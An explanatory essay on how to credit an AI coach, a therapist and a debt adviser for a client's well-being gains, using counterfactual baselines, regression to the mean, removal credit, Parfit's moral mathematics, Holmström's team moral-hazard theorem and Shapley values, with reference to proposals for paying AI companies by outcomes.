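# Counterfactual baselines for crediting an AI system with improvements in someone's life

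## What it means to credit one provider

When someone's life improves, several parties have often helped, such as a therapist, a caseworker, relatives and, increasingly, an AI system. Deciding how much of the improvement to credit to any one of them is partly a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, and partly a problem of fairness. It matters most when payment depends on the answer, as in contracts that pay for results. Here, "provider" means any party, human or AI, whose help may have contributed.

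Take a person who, at a bad time, starts six months of help from an AI coach (A), a therapist (T) and a debt adviser (D). By the end, their score on a well-being questionnaire has risen 16 points. Suppose also something that nobody could know in real life, namely what the score would have done under every other combination of helpers:

| Who helps | Rise in score | Points above the rise with no help |
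|---|---|---|
| No one | 4 | 0 |
| A | 8 | 4 |
| T | 10 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| A and T | 11 | 7 |
| A and D | 8 | 4 |
| T and D | 14 | 10 |
| A, T and D | 16 | 12 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. The debt adviser achieves nothing alone, perhaps because the person doesn't open their letters, but adds 4 points once a therapist has helped them start. The coach and the therapist add 4 and 6 points separately but only 7 together, as one would expect if both spend their early weeks on the same sleep routine.

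### Baseline, counterfactual and effect

A baseline is the outcome against which someone measures an improvement. The simplest is the person's own earlier state, called the own-past baseline, which gives a gain of 16 points. Against a baseline of no help, the gain is 12 points, which the three providers produced jointly. Measuring the coach's contribution requires another baseline, the coach's counterfactual, which is how the same person would have done over the same six months with the therapist and the debt adviser but without the coach.

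Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes. Let Y(S) stand for the rise in the score if the set of providers S helps. The person then has eight potential outcomes, one for each row of the table, and the effect of the coach is the actual outcome minus the counterfactual:

Y(A, T, D) − Y(T, D) = 16 − 14 = 2

16, 12 and 2 are all correct measurements of improvement, but only the 2 measures the coach's effect, and only when the coach works alongside these particular helpers. The effect depends on who else is helping, so no single number applies to every client. With nobody else helping, the coach's effect would be Y(A) − Y(no one) = 8 − 4 = 4. Alongside the therapist only, it would be 11 − 10 = 1.

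### What an average says about one person

Only one row of the table actually happens. The person had all three providers and the score rose 16 points, so the other seven rows can never be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better questionnaires don't solve it, because even a perfect measurement of the 16 would not reveal the 14.

One might try to get around this by taking the coach away for a month and seeing what happens. Doctors run trials of this kind on single patients, and they work fairly well when the drug wears off in days and the condition is stable. Coaching suits them poorly because its effects can last after the coach is gone. A habit learned in March will probably still be there in April, and a debt that has been cleared does not come back. The client will also have changed somewhat between signing up and month seven.

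The coach's effect is easier to estimate for a group than for one person. Suppose 200 people in similar situations all have a therapist and a debt adviser, and a lottery gives half of them the coach as well. Scores rise by an average of 16 points in the coached half and 14 in the other half. The 2-point difference estimates the average effect of adding the coach, without anyone having to observe an individual's counterfactual.

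An average effect of 2 points can arise in very different ways, though. Every client may have gained 2 points, or one in five may have gained 10 and the rest nothing. More alarmingly, six in ten may have gained 6 points while the other four in ten lost 4. Comparing the spread of scores in the two halves can narrow down the possibilities a little. So can splitting the group by, say, size of debt, but the results are still averages, only over people who are more alike. If nothing sets a client apart from the group, 2 points is a reasonable but uncertain guess at that client's gain.

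The average does support an estimate of the total effect. If 100 people had the coach, the coach added about 200 points among them, even though nobody can say how much of that went to each person. This is enough for a funder who pays by the group, but nobody could justify a bill itemized by client.

### How large an effect, and whose

So far this report has discussed estimation, which means working out how large an effect was. Evidence can in principle settle that, but it is not enough to settle apportionment, which means dividing a joint effect among the parties who produced it.

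The therapist and the debt adviser show why. Alone, the therapist is worth 6 points and the adviser 0, but together they are worth 10. The therapist can claim the extra 4 because the adviser achieved nothing alone, and the adviser can claim them because the therapist would have stopped at 6. They agree on every number in the table but disagree about how to divide the money, so they need a sharing rule, which someone has to choose and defend as fair. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which averages a provider's added contribution over every order in which the providers could have joined.

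This dispute arises only when providers' contributions overlap or depend on one another, which is probably normal when several people and a chatbot are all helping the same person. If contributions were additive, each provider's effect would be the same whoever else was helping, and the effects would sum to the joint gain.

Estimating a provider's effect is easily confused with deciding its fair share of the credit. If a good trial put the coach's effect at 2 points, the company behind the coach might treat payment for 2 points as its proven fair share, although no trial measures fairness. The opposite mistake is to divide the credit before estimating what the providers caused. If the three providers split the 16 points equally, each gets credit for about 5.3, and the total includes 4 points that none of them produced.

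### Regression to the mean

Something like those 4 points turns up almost anywhere that people seek help. Suppose someone's score each month is 40, 50 or 60, with equal odds and no trend, and they seek help only in a month when it is 40. The following month their score will average 50, a rise of 10 points, even if no one helps. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people measured at an unusually bad moment to be nearer their average later.

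Real moods carry over from month to month, which makes the rebound smaller. If a person starts d points below their usual level, and r is the correlation between their scores at the start and the end of the period, the expected rise without help is (1 − r) × d. A client who signs up 8 points below their usual level, with a correlation of 0.5 over six months, will on average gain 4 points from nothing at all. (Some of the unaided recovery in a real case would have other causes, such as a new job or the end of winter. The own-past baseline counts those too.)

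When the debt adviser works alone, the client's score rises 4 points and a before-and-after chart shows a modest success, even though the adviser's effect is zero. Recruiting more clients doesn't fix this, because the error is in the same direction each time. Averaging over 10,000 such clients would only give a very precise 4. Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate the effects of several providers at once. The coach, the therapist and the adviser all measure from the same low point, so each can truthfully report a 16-point rise, and a funder who paid all three on that basis would be paying for 48 points.

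Enrolling people at random moments would mostly avoid the problem, but people tend to book a therapist when they are at a low point. The usual remedy is a comparison group whose members started at a similar low point, since their scores rebound too.

### Why the question comes up for AI

AI companies mostly charge by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) or by subscription, and neither price depends on whether the customer ends up better off. That may be changing. Several prominent AI providers are promoting outcome-based pricing, according to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on contracts for AI services. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, ties payments for digital health care to outcomes under its ACCESS model.

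Some researchers also want to change what counts as success. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, a paper with authors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among others, make the case for AI that actively supports human flourishing. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and propose flourishing as a primary success criterion for AI, with a measure they call Return on Flourishing. The formula is the change in flourishing over a period divided by the resources invested:

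RoF = (F at the end − F at the start) / C

As written, the formula uses an own-past baseline. In the worked case, if the coaching costs $100, the coach returns 0.16 points per dollar. Replacing the starting score with the counterfactual lowers the return to 0.02, an eighth as much. Ruan and colleagues set a stricter standard in the text around the formula. They say that the measure should compare realized changes with an explicit counterfactual, and that an AI system should ordinarily scale up only if its counterfactual return is positive and holds up under different "attribution assumptions". They offer no rule for attribution, but they treat it as separate from the counterfactual when they discuss Social Return on Investment, an older accounting method whose results are sensitive to both. That distinction roughly matches the one between apportionment and estimation. They acknowledge that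 no field trial has yet validated the framework, and they call for randomized trials in which some people abstain from AI altogether.

*Market Intermediaries*, published in June 2025 by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit research group, sets out the most direct plan for paying AI companies by benefit. An intermediary is an AI agent that contracts on behalf of many consumers and pays suppliers for the good they do, as the consumers define it, rather than for hours or subscriptions. The paper's example is car repair. The intermediary finds out what each driver wants (a car that lasts, say, more than one that looks nice), groups drivers with similar needs, takes bids from garages, each with a floor and a ceiling price, and later checks how the cars are running. A confident garage can bid a wider range between the two prices. Financing covers the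 wait until the outcome is known. Klingefjord and Edelman want the same arrangement for AI assistants, so that AI companies earn more when users flourish than when users are merely hooked.

They argue that contracts like this already work in aircraft maintenance, health insurance and cloud computing because three conditions hold: the benefit is easy to quantify, it is cheap to check, and neither side knows much more than the other. They think powerful AI can extend all three conditions to goods that are harder to define. This is plausible for measurement. But in the aircraft and cloud examples, one supplier also controls most of the outcome. When a server goes down, it is usually fairly clear whose server it was. No single provider has that much control over a person's well-being. A reader's comment under the post made a similar point about gyms, whose effect on health depends on whether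 the member turns up and trains properly.

The proposal is fairly specific about how to measure outcomes. The intermediary would interview people about what they find meaningful and where their lives fall short of it, then check in repeatedly. The easiest method, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute, is for people to keep a profile of their fulfilled and unfulfilled sources of meaning, along with what has helped and what hasn't. The Institute also identifies gaming as a problem, and gives the example of garages bribing customers for false reviews. The record of what has helped is the closest the plan comes to attributing improvements to a provider, and it relies on the client's opinion. Clients are well placed to report how they feel, but they, like everyone else, never see what would have happened without the coach.

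The proposal does not say how to divide credit among several providers who have helped the same person, and neither does *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a longer research paper by Edelman and many co-authors. In that paper, the intermediary pays suppliers for their "measured contribution" to customers' flourishing, which assumes that the credit has already been divided. The paper's list of open questions covers the cost of measurement, bargaining power, manipulation and who should bear the risk. It also includes a question about interdependence among customers, whose flourishing depends on their communities, but not among providers.

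Edelman gave an example in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. An intermediary could bundle 10,000 people who use Anthropic's chatbot Claude for personal growth, and pay Anthropic more than it would otherwise get if they grow and less if they don't. That is enough people to estimate Claude's average effect quite well, provided that some of them, chosen at random, go without it for a while. Edelman described no such comparison, and without one the contract would pay for growth from every source, including the recovery people would have made anyway after turning to a chatbot in a bad month.

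The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a pilot with 200 people for the summer of 2025, in which an AI intermediary would direct money to the organizers of social events and outings. Its funding page, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities), describes trials with groups of 12 to 20, followed by the full test, in which the AI would have $20,000 to allocate. The plan also includes a comparison with participants' ordinary spending and a published paper. That comparison is an attempt at a counterfactual for the intermediary as a whole, but it would not show what any single organizer had contributed. The institute acknowledges there that the 200 volunteers would not include people who set out to game such a system.

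According to an update on the same page, the project is funded and well under way, and will share early results soon. In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* asked for volunteers to test an app that suggests small activities to do with a friend. The contracting system was to follow once the app worked well. As of April 2026, the institute's list of posts included no results from the pilot.

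## Credit by removal: what would be lost without one provider

An intermediary that pays by results, of the kind the Meaning Alignment Institute proposes, would need a rule for crediting each provider who has helped the same person. One simple rule is removal credit, the loss that would follow if one provider were absent and all the others stayed. In the case of the coach (A), the therapist (T) and the debt adviser (D), who together added 12 points, it compares the 12 with what the other two would have achieved:

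| Provider | Removal credit | Effect when acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 10 = 2 | 4 |
| T | 12 − 4 = 8 | 6 |
| D | 12 − 7 = 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 15 | 10 |

The removal credits sum to 15, although the client gained only 12 points from all this help. The effects of each provider acting alone sum to 10, which doesn't match the client's gain either.

We can find the extra 3 points by splitting the 12 according to which providers produced them. Alone, the coach brings 4 points and the therapist 6, but their work partly overlaps, which takes off 3. The therapist and the adviser achieve 4 more together than apart, and having all three providers adds 1 more. That makes 4 + 6 − 3 + 4 + 1 = 12. Removing a provider removes every item that depends on it. The 4-point bonus is lost if either the therapist or the adviser goes, so both get full credit for it, and all three get full credit for the last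 point. The 3-point overlap is subtracted twice, once from the coach's credit and once from the therapist's. The credits therefore sum to 4 + 6 − (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 15.

Economists call two providers complements if each makes the other more useful, and substitutes if each makes the other less useful. Removal credit counts the joint gains of complements more than once and undercounts those of substitutes. Measuring each provider's effect without the others produces the opposite errors, which is why the debt adviser gets nothing in the last column. Overcounting and undercounting can cancel, so credits that sum to 12 would not prove that the providers worked independently.

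### When either would do, and when both are needed

Suppose the coach and the therapist could each raise the score by 10 points alone, and together they also raise it by 10. Removing either one would not lower the score, so both removal credits are zero even though the client is 10 points better off. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Now suppose neither could raise the score alone, but together they raise it by 10. Removing either one would lose all 10 points, so each gets credit for 10, and the credits sum to 20.

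Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* has examples of removal credit adding up to less and to more than the total value produced. If either Newton or Leibniz had never lived, the other would still have invented calculus, so removal credit gives neither of them anything. If two donors each put $1,000 into a $2,000 project that yields 15 units of good and fails without full funding, each can claim all 15 units.

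Overdetermination may be especially common for AI coaches. A client who hadn't signed up with one chatbot might well have opened another and got much the same advice. The first chatbot's removal credit would then be close to zero, however good its advice was. Sempere similarly argues that the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodized salt, has zero counterfactual value if another organization would have taken its place.

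### Parfit on joint rescues

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses both kinds of case in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". The first mistake is the view that each person who helps produces an equal share of the total benefit. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, who can all be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise the lift. Four people are already going to do this, and you could join them as a fifth or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. On the equal-share view, joining would credit you with saving 20 lives, more than the ten you could save elsewhere. But the four would save all the miners without you, so joining them would save no additional lives and leave the other ten people to die.

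In a second case, the rescue needs you as its fourth member, and you could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Your equal share of the lives saved is only 25, but if you left to save the 50, a hundred people would die.

Parfit tries to repair the equal-share view by adjusting each share for its effect on the others. When you join as an unneeded fifth, the other four drop from 25 lives each to 20, a combined loss of 20 that cancels your own share. When you are the indispensable fourth, you add 75 to the others' shares, which makes 100 with your own 25. The adjusted figure is always the total with you minus the total without you, which is removal credit. Parfit accepts the consequence that each of the four rescuers counts as saving all hundred miners, since each does so with the others' help.

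Overdetermination is harder for this view. If two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed, the victim would still have died without either one of them. By the removal test neither shooter does any harm, which looks absurd. Parfit keeps the test for single acts and adds a second principle. An act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and an act that benefits nobody by itself can be right because it belongs to a set that together benefits people. The relevant group is the smallest one such that the harm or benefit would not have occurred if all its members had acted differently. Without the word "smallest", Parfit points out, the group of killers could include someone uninvolved, such as Fred Astaire. On this account the interchangeable coach and therapist together gave the client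 10 points, although neither gave any individually.

There isn't always one smallest group. If five people stand on the platform when four are enough, the miners die only if at least two step off, and any of the ten possible pairs would be enough. Parfit's answer relies on what people knew. He argues that someone who believes the group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. That is good advice for a volunteer deciding whether to go, but it doesn't help divide a reward among five people who have already turned up.

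Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, raises the more serious objection that under Parfit's own removal test, neither the individual shooters nor the pair do any harm. To find out whether one shooter did harm, Parfit imagines the nearest alternative without that shot, in which the other person still fires. The same test for the pair should use the nearest alternative in which the pair of shots doesn't happen. Only one shot has to be missing for that, and the victim still dies from the other. Parfit instead compares the killing with a world in which neither person fires, and Petersson thinks this choice is arbitrary. Petersson would explain the wrong by what each shot does on its own, which is to set off a chain of events that tends toward the death.

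The objection seems right as a point about consistency, and later philosophers haven't settled the matter. Jedenheim Edling, in *A New Principle of Plural Harm* (2021), notes that many commentators find Parfit's version inadequate, and offers a revision. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, doubt that an appeal to groups can solve the problem at all. The parties to a contract can partly avoid the dispute by specifying that the baseline for the group is no help from anyone. Even then, they would know only that the coach and the therapist together earned credit for 10 points, and would still have to divide it.

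### Paying each provider its removal credit

Suppose a funder values each point at $100 and pays every provider its removal credit at that price. The coach gets $200, the therapist $800 and the adviser $500, so the funder pays $1,500 for an improvement worth $1,200. With two indispensable providers, it would pay double the improvement's value. With two interchangeable ones, it would pay nothing, even though the improvement would be lost if both quit.

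Multiplying each payment by 12/15 brings the total to $1,200, but scaling can't help when the credits are all zero. It also removes the best feature of removal credit as a way to pay people, which is that each provider earns the full value of any improvement they add. The coach's counterfactual, a rise of 14 points, doesn't depend on how hard the coach works, so if better coaching raises the client's score by one more point, the coach earns the full $100 that the point is worth. After scaling, each provider earns less than that for an extra point, and some improvements that are worth making no longer pay enough to justify the provider's effort.

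In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström proved that no rule can both keep the full incentive and pay out exactly $1,200 when pay can depend only on the joint result.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) states the theorem and fills the gaps in its proof. Each member i of a team of two or more chooses an effort aᵢ, which costs that member vᵢ(aᵢ). Together the efforts produce an output worth x, and the payer can see x but not the efforts. A sharing rule pays member i sᵢ(x), and it is balanced if the payments always add up to x. A set of efforts is efficient if it maximizes the output minus all the costs. The theorem is that no balanced rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own effort.

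The proof is short if pay varies smoothly with output. At the efficient point, a little more effort by any member adds exactly as much output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

For members to choose that effort for themselves, a little more of it must add as much to their pay as it costs them:

sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so every member must receive all of the last dollar produced. A balanced rule distributes only one dollar for each dollar produced, so it can't do this for two or more members.

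Border's full proof also rules out pay rules with jumps, such as a bonus or a fine. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount, such as $1. Any member could have caused this by slacking and would have saved about $1 of effort. The payer can't tell who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by at least about $1 to deter them all. With three members, the cuts total at least about $3, but a balanced rule can cut total pay by only $1 because output has fallen by only $1.

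If an extra hour of a therapist's time costs $50 and produces $90 of benefit, the hour is worth providing. But if the benefit is split equally among three parties, the therapist receives $30 and doesn't work the extra hour.

The theorem assumes that output rises smoothly with everyone's effort, with diminishing returns, that each extra unit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last, and that the efficient plan needs some effort from every member and leaves a surplus. It also assumes that members care only about money and their own effort, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have. These assumptions fit a company selling an AI coach fairly well, if "effort" means spending on the product, but they fit a client's sister poorly. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the result doesn't generally hold when members dislike risk.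 A balanced "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one member after a bad result, can then sometimes produce efficient effort, though a health service seems unlikely to offer one.

Holmström's own remedy is to give up the balance and bring in an outside party. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus is larger than the cost of that member's effort, but the bonuses total less than the output. A member who slacks saves some effort but loses the whole bonus, so nobody slacks if the others do their part. The outsider keeps the money when the team misses the target. If the members kept it, they would be tempted to share it among themselves, and the threat of losing the bonus would not be credible. The model's weakness for crediting providers is that it leaves out luck. A client's well-being can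 dip because of a bereavement or a bad flu, and then three providers who did everything right would go unpaid.

A funder could serve as the outsider, and it could also start from removal credit. It could fix the three counterfactuals in the contract, pay each provider $100 for every point above its own, and charge each a flat fee of $100. At the expected result, the providers would receive $1,200 in total, and each would still earn $100 for an extra point. But if the client ends up one point lower, the funder loses $100 of benefit and pays $300 less, so it gains $200 overall. It could secretly pay the coach $150 to slack, and both would profit. Eswaran and Kotwal made this kind of objection to Holmström's remedy in 1984. 鵜野 (2024) reviews their argument in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organization") and concludes that an outsider who breaks the balance may behave badly too, so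 the efficient result is no longer guaranteed.

Providers can also inflate their removal credit by making themselves harder to do without. The therapist's credit is 8 because the coach and the adviser would still achieve 4 points together if the therapist were removed. If the therapist arranged the client's care so that those two could achieve nothing without the therapist, the credit would rise to 12 with no benefit to the client. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström similarly warned that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead to collusion. He had also come to think that strong financial incentives inside firms are often best avoided.

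### Deciding whether to keep one provider

None of this counts much against using removal credit to guide decisions, where the case for it is strongest. Suppose, in a case with the same structure as Parfit's two rescues, that the coach costs $300, the adviser costs $450 and a point is still worth $100. Dividing the 12 points equally would credit each provider with 4, worth $400, so we would keep the coach and drop the adviser. Both decisions would be wrong. Dropping the coach would save $300 and lose 2 points, worth $200, while dropping the adviser would save $450 and lose 5 points, worth $500.

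For this purpose it doesn't matter that the credits sum to 15. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends such sums with the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges in favor are each responsible for the win, because it would not have happened without any one of them. That seems right, since each credit measures what would be lost if one provider were absent, and there is no reason these losses should add up to a particular total.

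A funder can't act on several removal credits at once. The interchangeable coach and therapist each have a removal credit of zero, so the funder can safely drop either one, but dropping both loses all 10 points. The credits also change after every decision. Once the coach is gone, the adviser's removal credit falls from 5 points to 4, because the therapist achieves 6 alone and 10 with the adviser. The adviser is then no longer worth the $450 price.

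In a harder case from Sempere, twenty people can each be an indispensable part of a joint project worth 100 units or work alone and produce 10. He argues that if they all seek the most removal credit, they will choose the joint project, where each can claim 100, and produce 100 units instead of 200. This is a real danger, but it depends on what they expect of one another. Someone who expects the other 19 to work alone would get no credit for joining the project, and so will work alone too. If the group is already committed to the project, one person leaving would make things worse, because the group would lose 100 units and gain only 10. The problem arises because each person decides separately. Parfit advises people in such cases to ask whether the group could do better by changing course together and, if so, to try to persuade it.

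A payer also needs to separate credit for the past six months, which depends on how the client would have done if they had never had the coach, from a decision about the next six months, which depends on what would happen if the coach left now. A client who has come to rely on the coach might lose more when it leaves than they gained when it arrived. A randomized holdout can estimate the average of either effect, depending on whether clients are randomized before anyone has the coach or after everyone does.

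## Shapley values: dividing the joint result

The removal credits of the coach (A), the therapist (T) and the debt adviser (D) add up to 15 points, but the three together gave the client only 12. To make the credits add up, we can imagine the providers joining one at a time and credit each with the points it adds. The credits then always sum to 12, because they are the steps from no help to full help. But each provider's credit depends on the order. The therapist adds 3 points when joining after the coach and 10 after the debt adviser.

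The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. Three providers can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | T adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, T, D | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A, D, T | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| T, A, D | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| T, D, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D, A, T | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| D, T, A | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 2.83 | 6.83 | 2.33 |

The averages sum to 12, apart from rounding. The orders are imaginary, so it doesn't matter who really came first. Lloyd Shapley, who invented the rule, described the value in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

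In the general formula, v(S) is the number of points that a set of providers S adds to what the client would have gained with no help, |S| is the number of providers in S, and n is the number of providers in all. Provider i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, join before i. The coach joins first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second in the rest, half the time after the therapist and half the time after the adviser:

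(1/3 × 4) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 2) = 2.83

The adviser gets 2.33 points, down from 5 under removal credit, because in half of the orders the adviser arrives before the therapist and adds nothing. The coach gets slightly more than under removal credit, because removal credit always treats the coach as the last to arrive, when the therapist has already dealt with the sleep routine.

The rule also works when removal credits don't add up to the joint result. If the coach and the therapist could each raise the score by 10 points alone but no further together, each gets 5. If neither could raise it alone but together they raise it by 10, each also gets 5. Both divisions look fair, but the Shapley values are the same even though losing one provider would leave the score unchanged in the first case and eliminate the whole gain in the second.

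### What the rule assumes about fairness

Four conditions, or axioms, pick out the Shapley value. Each of them excludes a rule that satisfies the other three:

| Axiom | Meaning | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The credits sum to the joint result | Removal credit |
| Symmetry | Providers who add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same credit | Crediting everyone in one fixed order of joining |
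| Null player | A provider who adds nothing to any combination gets nothing | Equal shares |
| Additivity | Dividing two results separately and adding up the credits gives the same answer as dividing their sum | Removal credit scaled to the right total |

Shapley proved in *A value for n-person games* (1953) that no other rule satisfies them all. (The paper has three axioms, because one of them combines efficiency with the null player condition.)

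The proof uses the same kind of breakdown as the previous section, which split the 12 points into 4 from the coach, 6 from the therapist, −3 for their overlap, 4 that need both the therapist and the adviser, and 1 that needs all three. The coach is a null player in the piece that needs only the therapist and the adviser, so the coach gets none of its 4 points, and the other two get 2 each by symmetry and efficiency. The axioms determine how to divide every other piece in the same way, and additivity lets us add up the results. The coach gets 4 − 1.5 + 0.33 = 2.83, as before. Any table of outcomes breaks down into such pieces, so only one division satisfies the axioms.

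The axioms are more debatable as principles of fairness than they look. Efficiency requires dividing the whole gain among the listed providers, which leaves no share for luck, or for the client's own work unless the client is listed. The null player condition gives no credit for trying hard and failing. It also gives none to a crisis line that was available all winter if, in every combination, the client never needed to call.

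Additivity is the hardest condition to defend as fair, since it is mostly a requirement for consistent bookkeeping, but it is not essential. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces both additivity and the null player condition with strong monotonicity, which requires that a provider's credit not fall if its added contribution to every combination rises or stays the same. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this again leaves only the Shapley value. Strong monotonicity is a natural requirement for a rule that divides credit, because without it a provider could contribute more to every combination and receive less credit.

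Shapley's paper also assumes, as earlier game theory did, that utility is objective and transferable between players. Players can transfer dollars but not points on a well-being questionnaire, so a contract has to price the points before it divides anything. If a funder cares more about the first 5 points than the last 5, the table should include those different prices, which change the shares.

Shapley values can give each provider full incentives even though the credits sum to the joint result. Holmström's theorem rules this out only for pay that depends on the joint result alone, and the Shapley value depends on the whole table. If the coach improves enough to add one more point in every combination that includes it, its Shapley value rises by a full point. In practice, a funder would probably estimate the table once, in a trial, and afterwards track only clients who have all three providers.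 An extra point then changes only the bottom row of the table, and the coach gets a third of it.

### Equal treatment for a person and a program

Symmetry gives interchangeable providers equal shares, regardless of what they are or what their work costs. Suppose a chatbot and a therapist would each raise the score by 10 points, alone or together, and a point is worth $100. Each gets $500. If the therapist's work cost $600 and the chatbot's cost $20, the therapist loses $100 and the software company makes $480. Subtracting the costs before dividing gives the same final figures, because of additivity.

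Equal treatment seems right if credit determines what a funder pays for well-being. The funder has no obvious reason to pay more for a point because a person produced it, and doing so would favor the more expensive way of helping. If credit is closer to gratitude or recognition, equal treatment is much less appealing, because only the therapist made a sacrifice, giving up several afternoons.

Sempere discusses a version of this problem in *Shapley Values II* (2020), the sequel to the essay on Newton and Leibniz. A charitable project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter Parasite hears about it and phones Anna Altruist, who supplies everything. In a second version, Pamela Philanthropist phones Anna and they split the money and the hours. Peter and Pamela get the same Shapley value, because in each version the project needed the phone call. A chatbot could easily be in Peter's position.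 If a client sees a therapist only because a chatbot suggested it in one message, and the therapy adds 6 points, the chatbot gets 3 of them.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* notes that several mathematicians have changed the axioms to get other rules. One could drop symmetry and give people more weight than programs, but somebody would then have to choose the weights, and every provider would lobby to raise its own. A difference between people and programs that matters more for payment is that a company can copy a program at almost no cost and register each copy as a separate provider.

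### The dispute over credit and decisions

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, have debated whether to use Shapley values instead of counterfactual credit. In *Shapley values*, Sempere argues that they end double counting. When two donors fund a project that is worth 15 units and needs them both, each gets credit for 7.5 units rather than 15. If each could have produced 10 units elsewhere, comparing 7.5 with 10 leads both to choose the better option. Sempere applies the same reasoning to costs. If saving a life requires four organizations to spend $5,000 each, every one of them can claim to have saved a life for $5,000. But saving the next life will cost $20,000, which is the figure Shapley values give.

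In a comment that Sempere quotes in *Shapley Values II*, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to a simple use of the Shapley value. Suppose the first donor has already paid, and the second can either complete the joint project and create 15 units, or create 10 elsewhere. The second donor would get credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so a donor who maximizes Shapley value would choose the worse option. Ord suggested treating people who have already committed as part of the environment, and sharing credit only among those whose decisions are still "live". Sempere replied that this invites manipulation, because anyone who commits early to a pet project can draw in other people's money.

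Both have a point, but about different situations. If the therapist and the adviser have signed contracts for the next six months, nobody is acting strategically, and the coach is worth the 2 points it would add. (With only one player whose participation is undecided, the Shapley value equals removal credit.) But when a large foundation funds the same charities every year, other donors will learn to wait for it or to give first.

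Some critics go further and argue that people who share a goal should choose their actions jointly, without considering credit. The worked case supports them. Suppose the therapist stays in any event, the coach costs $300, and the adviser costs $350, which is less than in the earlier example. At $100 a point, the coach's Shapley value is $283 and the adviser's is $233. Both values are below the prices, so a funder who compared them would drop both and get $600 of benefit from the therapist alone. Keeping the adviser as well would give $1,000 of benefit, or $650 after paying the adviser. Removal credit supports this better choice, because the coach's is only $200 and the adviser's is at least $400.

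But removal credit fails when two providers cost $600 each and achieve nothing alone and 10 points together, a benefit of $1,000. Removing either provider loses the whole benefit, so each seems to be worth $1,000, yet the pair costs $1,200. Each provider's Shapley value is $500, which is less than its cost, so a funder using Shapley values would correctly drop both.

A funder who has the whole table needs neither rule, because it can subtract the costs from every row and choose the best one. Defenders of Shapley values can answer that a proper calculation includes what each party could do elsewhere, as Sempere's does. In Parfit's first rescue, you can join four people who can save 100 lives without you, or save ten others by yourself. Sempere's method gives you 28 lives for leaving and 26 for staying, so you correctly leave. But working out the inputs requires finding the total for each plan,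 and those totals already show that leaving saves 110 lives and staying saves 100.

Sempere is more cautious in the second essay, which separates five uses of credit: coordinating, awarding, punishing, incentivizing and dividing the spoils. Shapley values seem best suited to the last, where the work is over and a fixed sum has to be distributed.

### Filling in the table

To divide even a fixed sum, a funder needs to know the outcome under every combination of providers. Three providers have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, but each client experiences only one. Ordinary records cover the combinations poorly because hardly anybody sees only a debt adviser, and those who do probably differ from clients who also see a therapist.

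A factorial trial solves this for groups. It randomizes each provider separately, so that about an eighth of the clients get no help, an eighth get only the coach, and so on through the table. The average outcome for each combination estimates one row. Some rows are hard to fill. Few clinics would think it ethical to leave a distressed client with no help, and a trial can't randomly assign someone a sister. A trial would normally use ordinary care in place of "no one" and divide only what the randomized providers add to that.

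Factorial trials measure average effects efficiently because every client contributes to the estimate for every provider. But with equal numbers of clients in each group, detecting an interaction (the extra gain or loss when two providers work together) takes about four times as many clients as detecting an average effect of the same size, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

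Suppose that 800 clients enter the trial, 100 in each cell, and that scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate of the one point that needs all three providers would have a standard error of 2.8, so we would learn almost nothing about it. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 25,600 clients. We can estimate the Shapley value without measuring every interaction precisely, because it averages over all eight cells. The coach's share would be around 2.83, with a standard error of about 0.75. The margin is still wide (roughly 1.4 to 4.3 points), but the standard error is about half that of the coach's removal credit, which uses only two of the cells.

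With ten providers, however, the trial would need 1,024 cells to cover every combination, so 1,000 clients would not be enough to put even one person in each. The analysts would have to assume that most interactions are zero.

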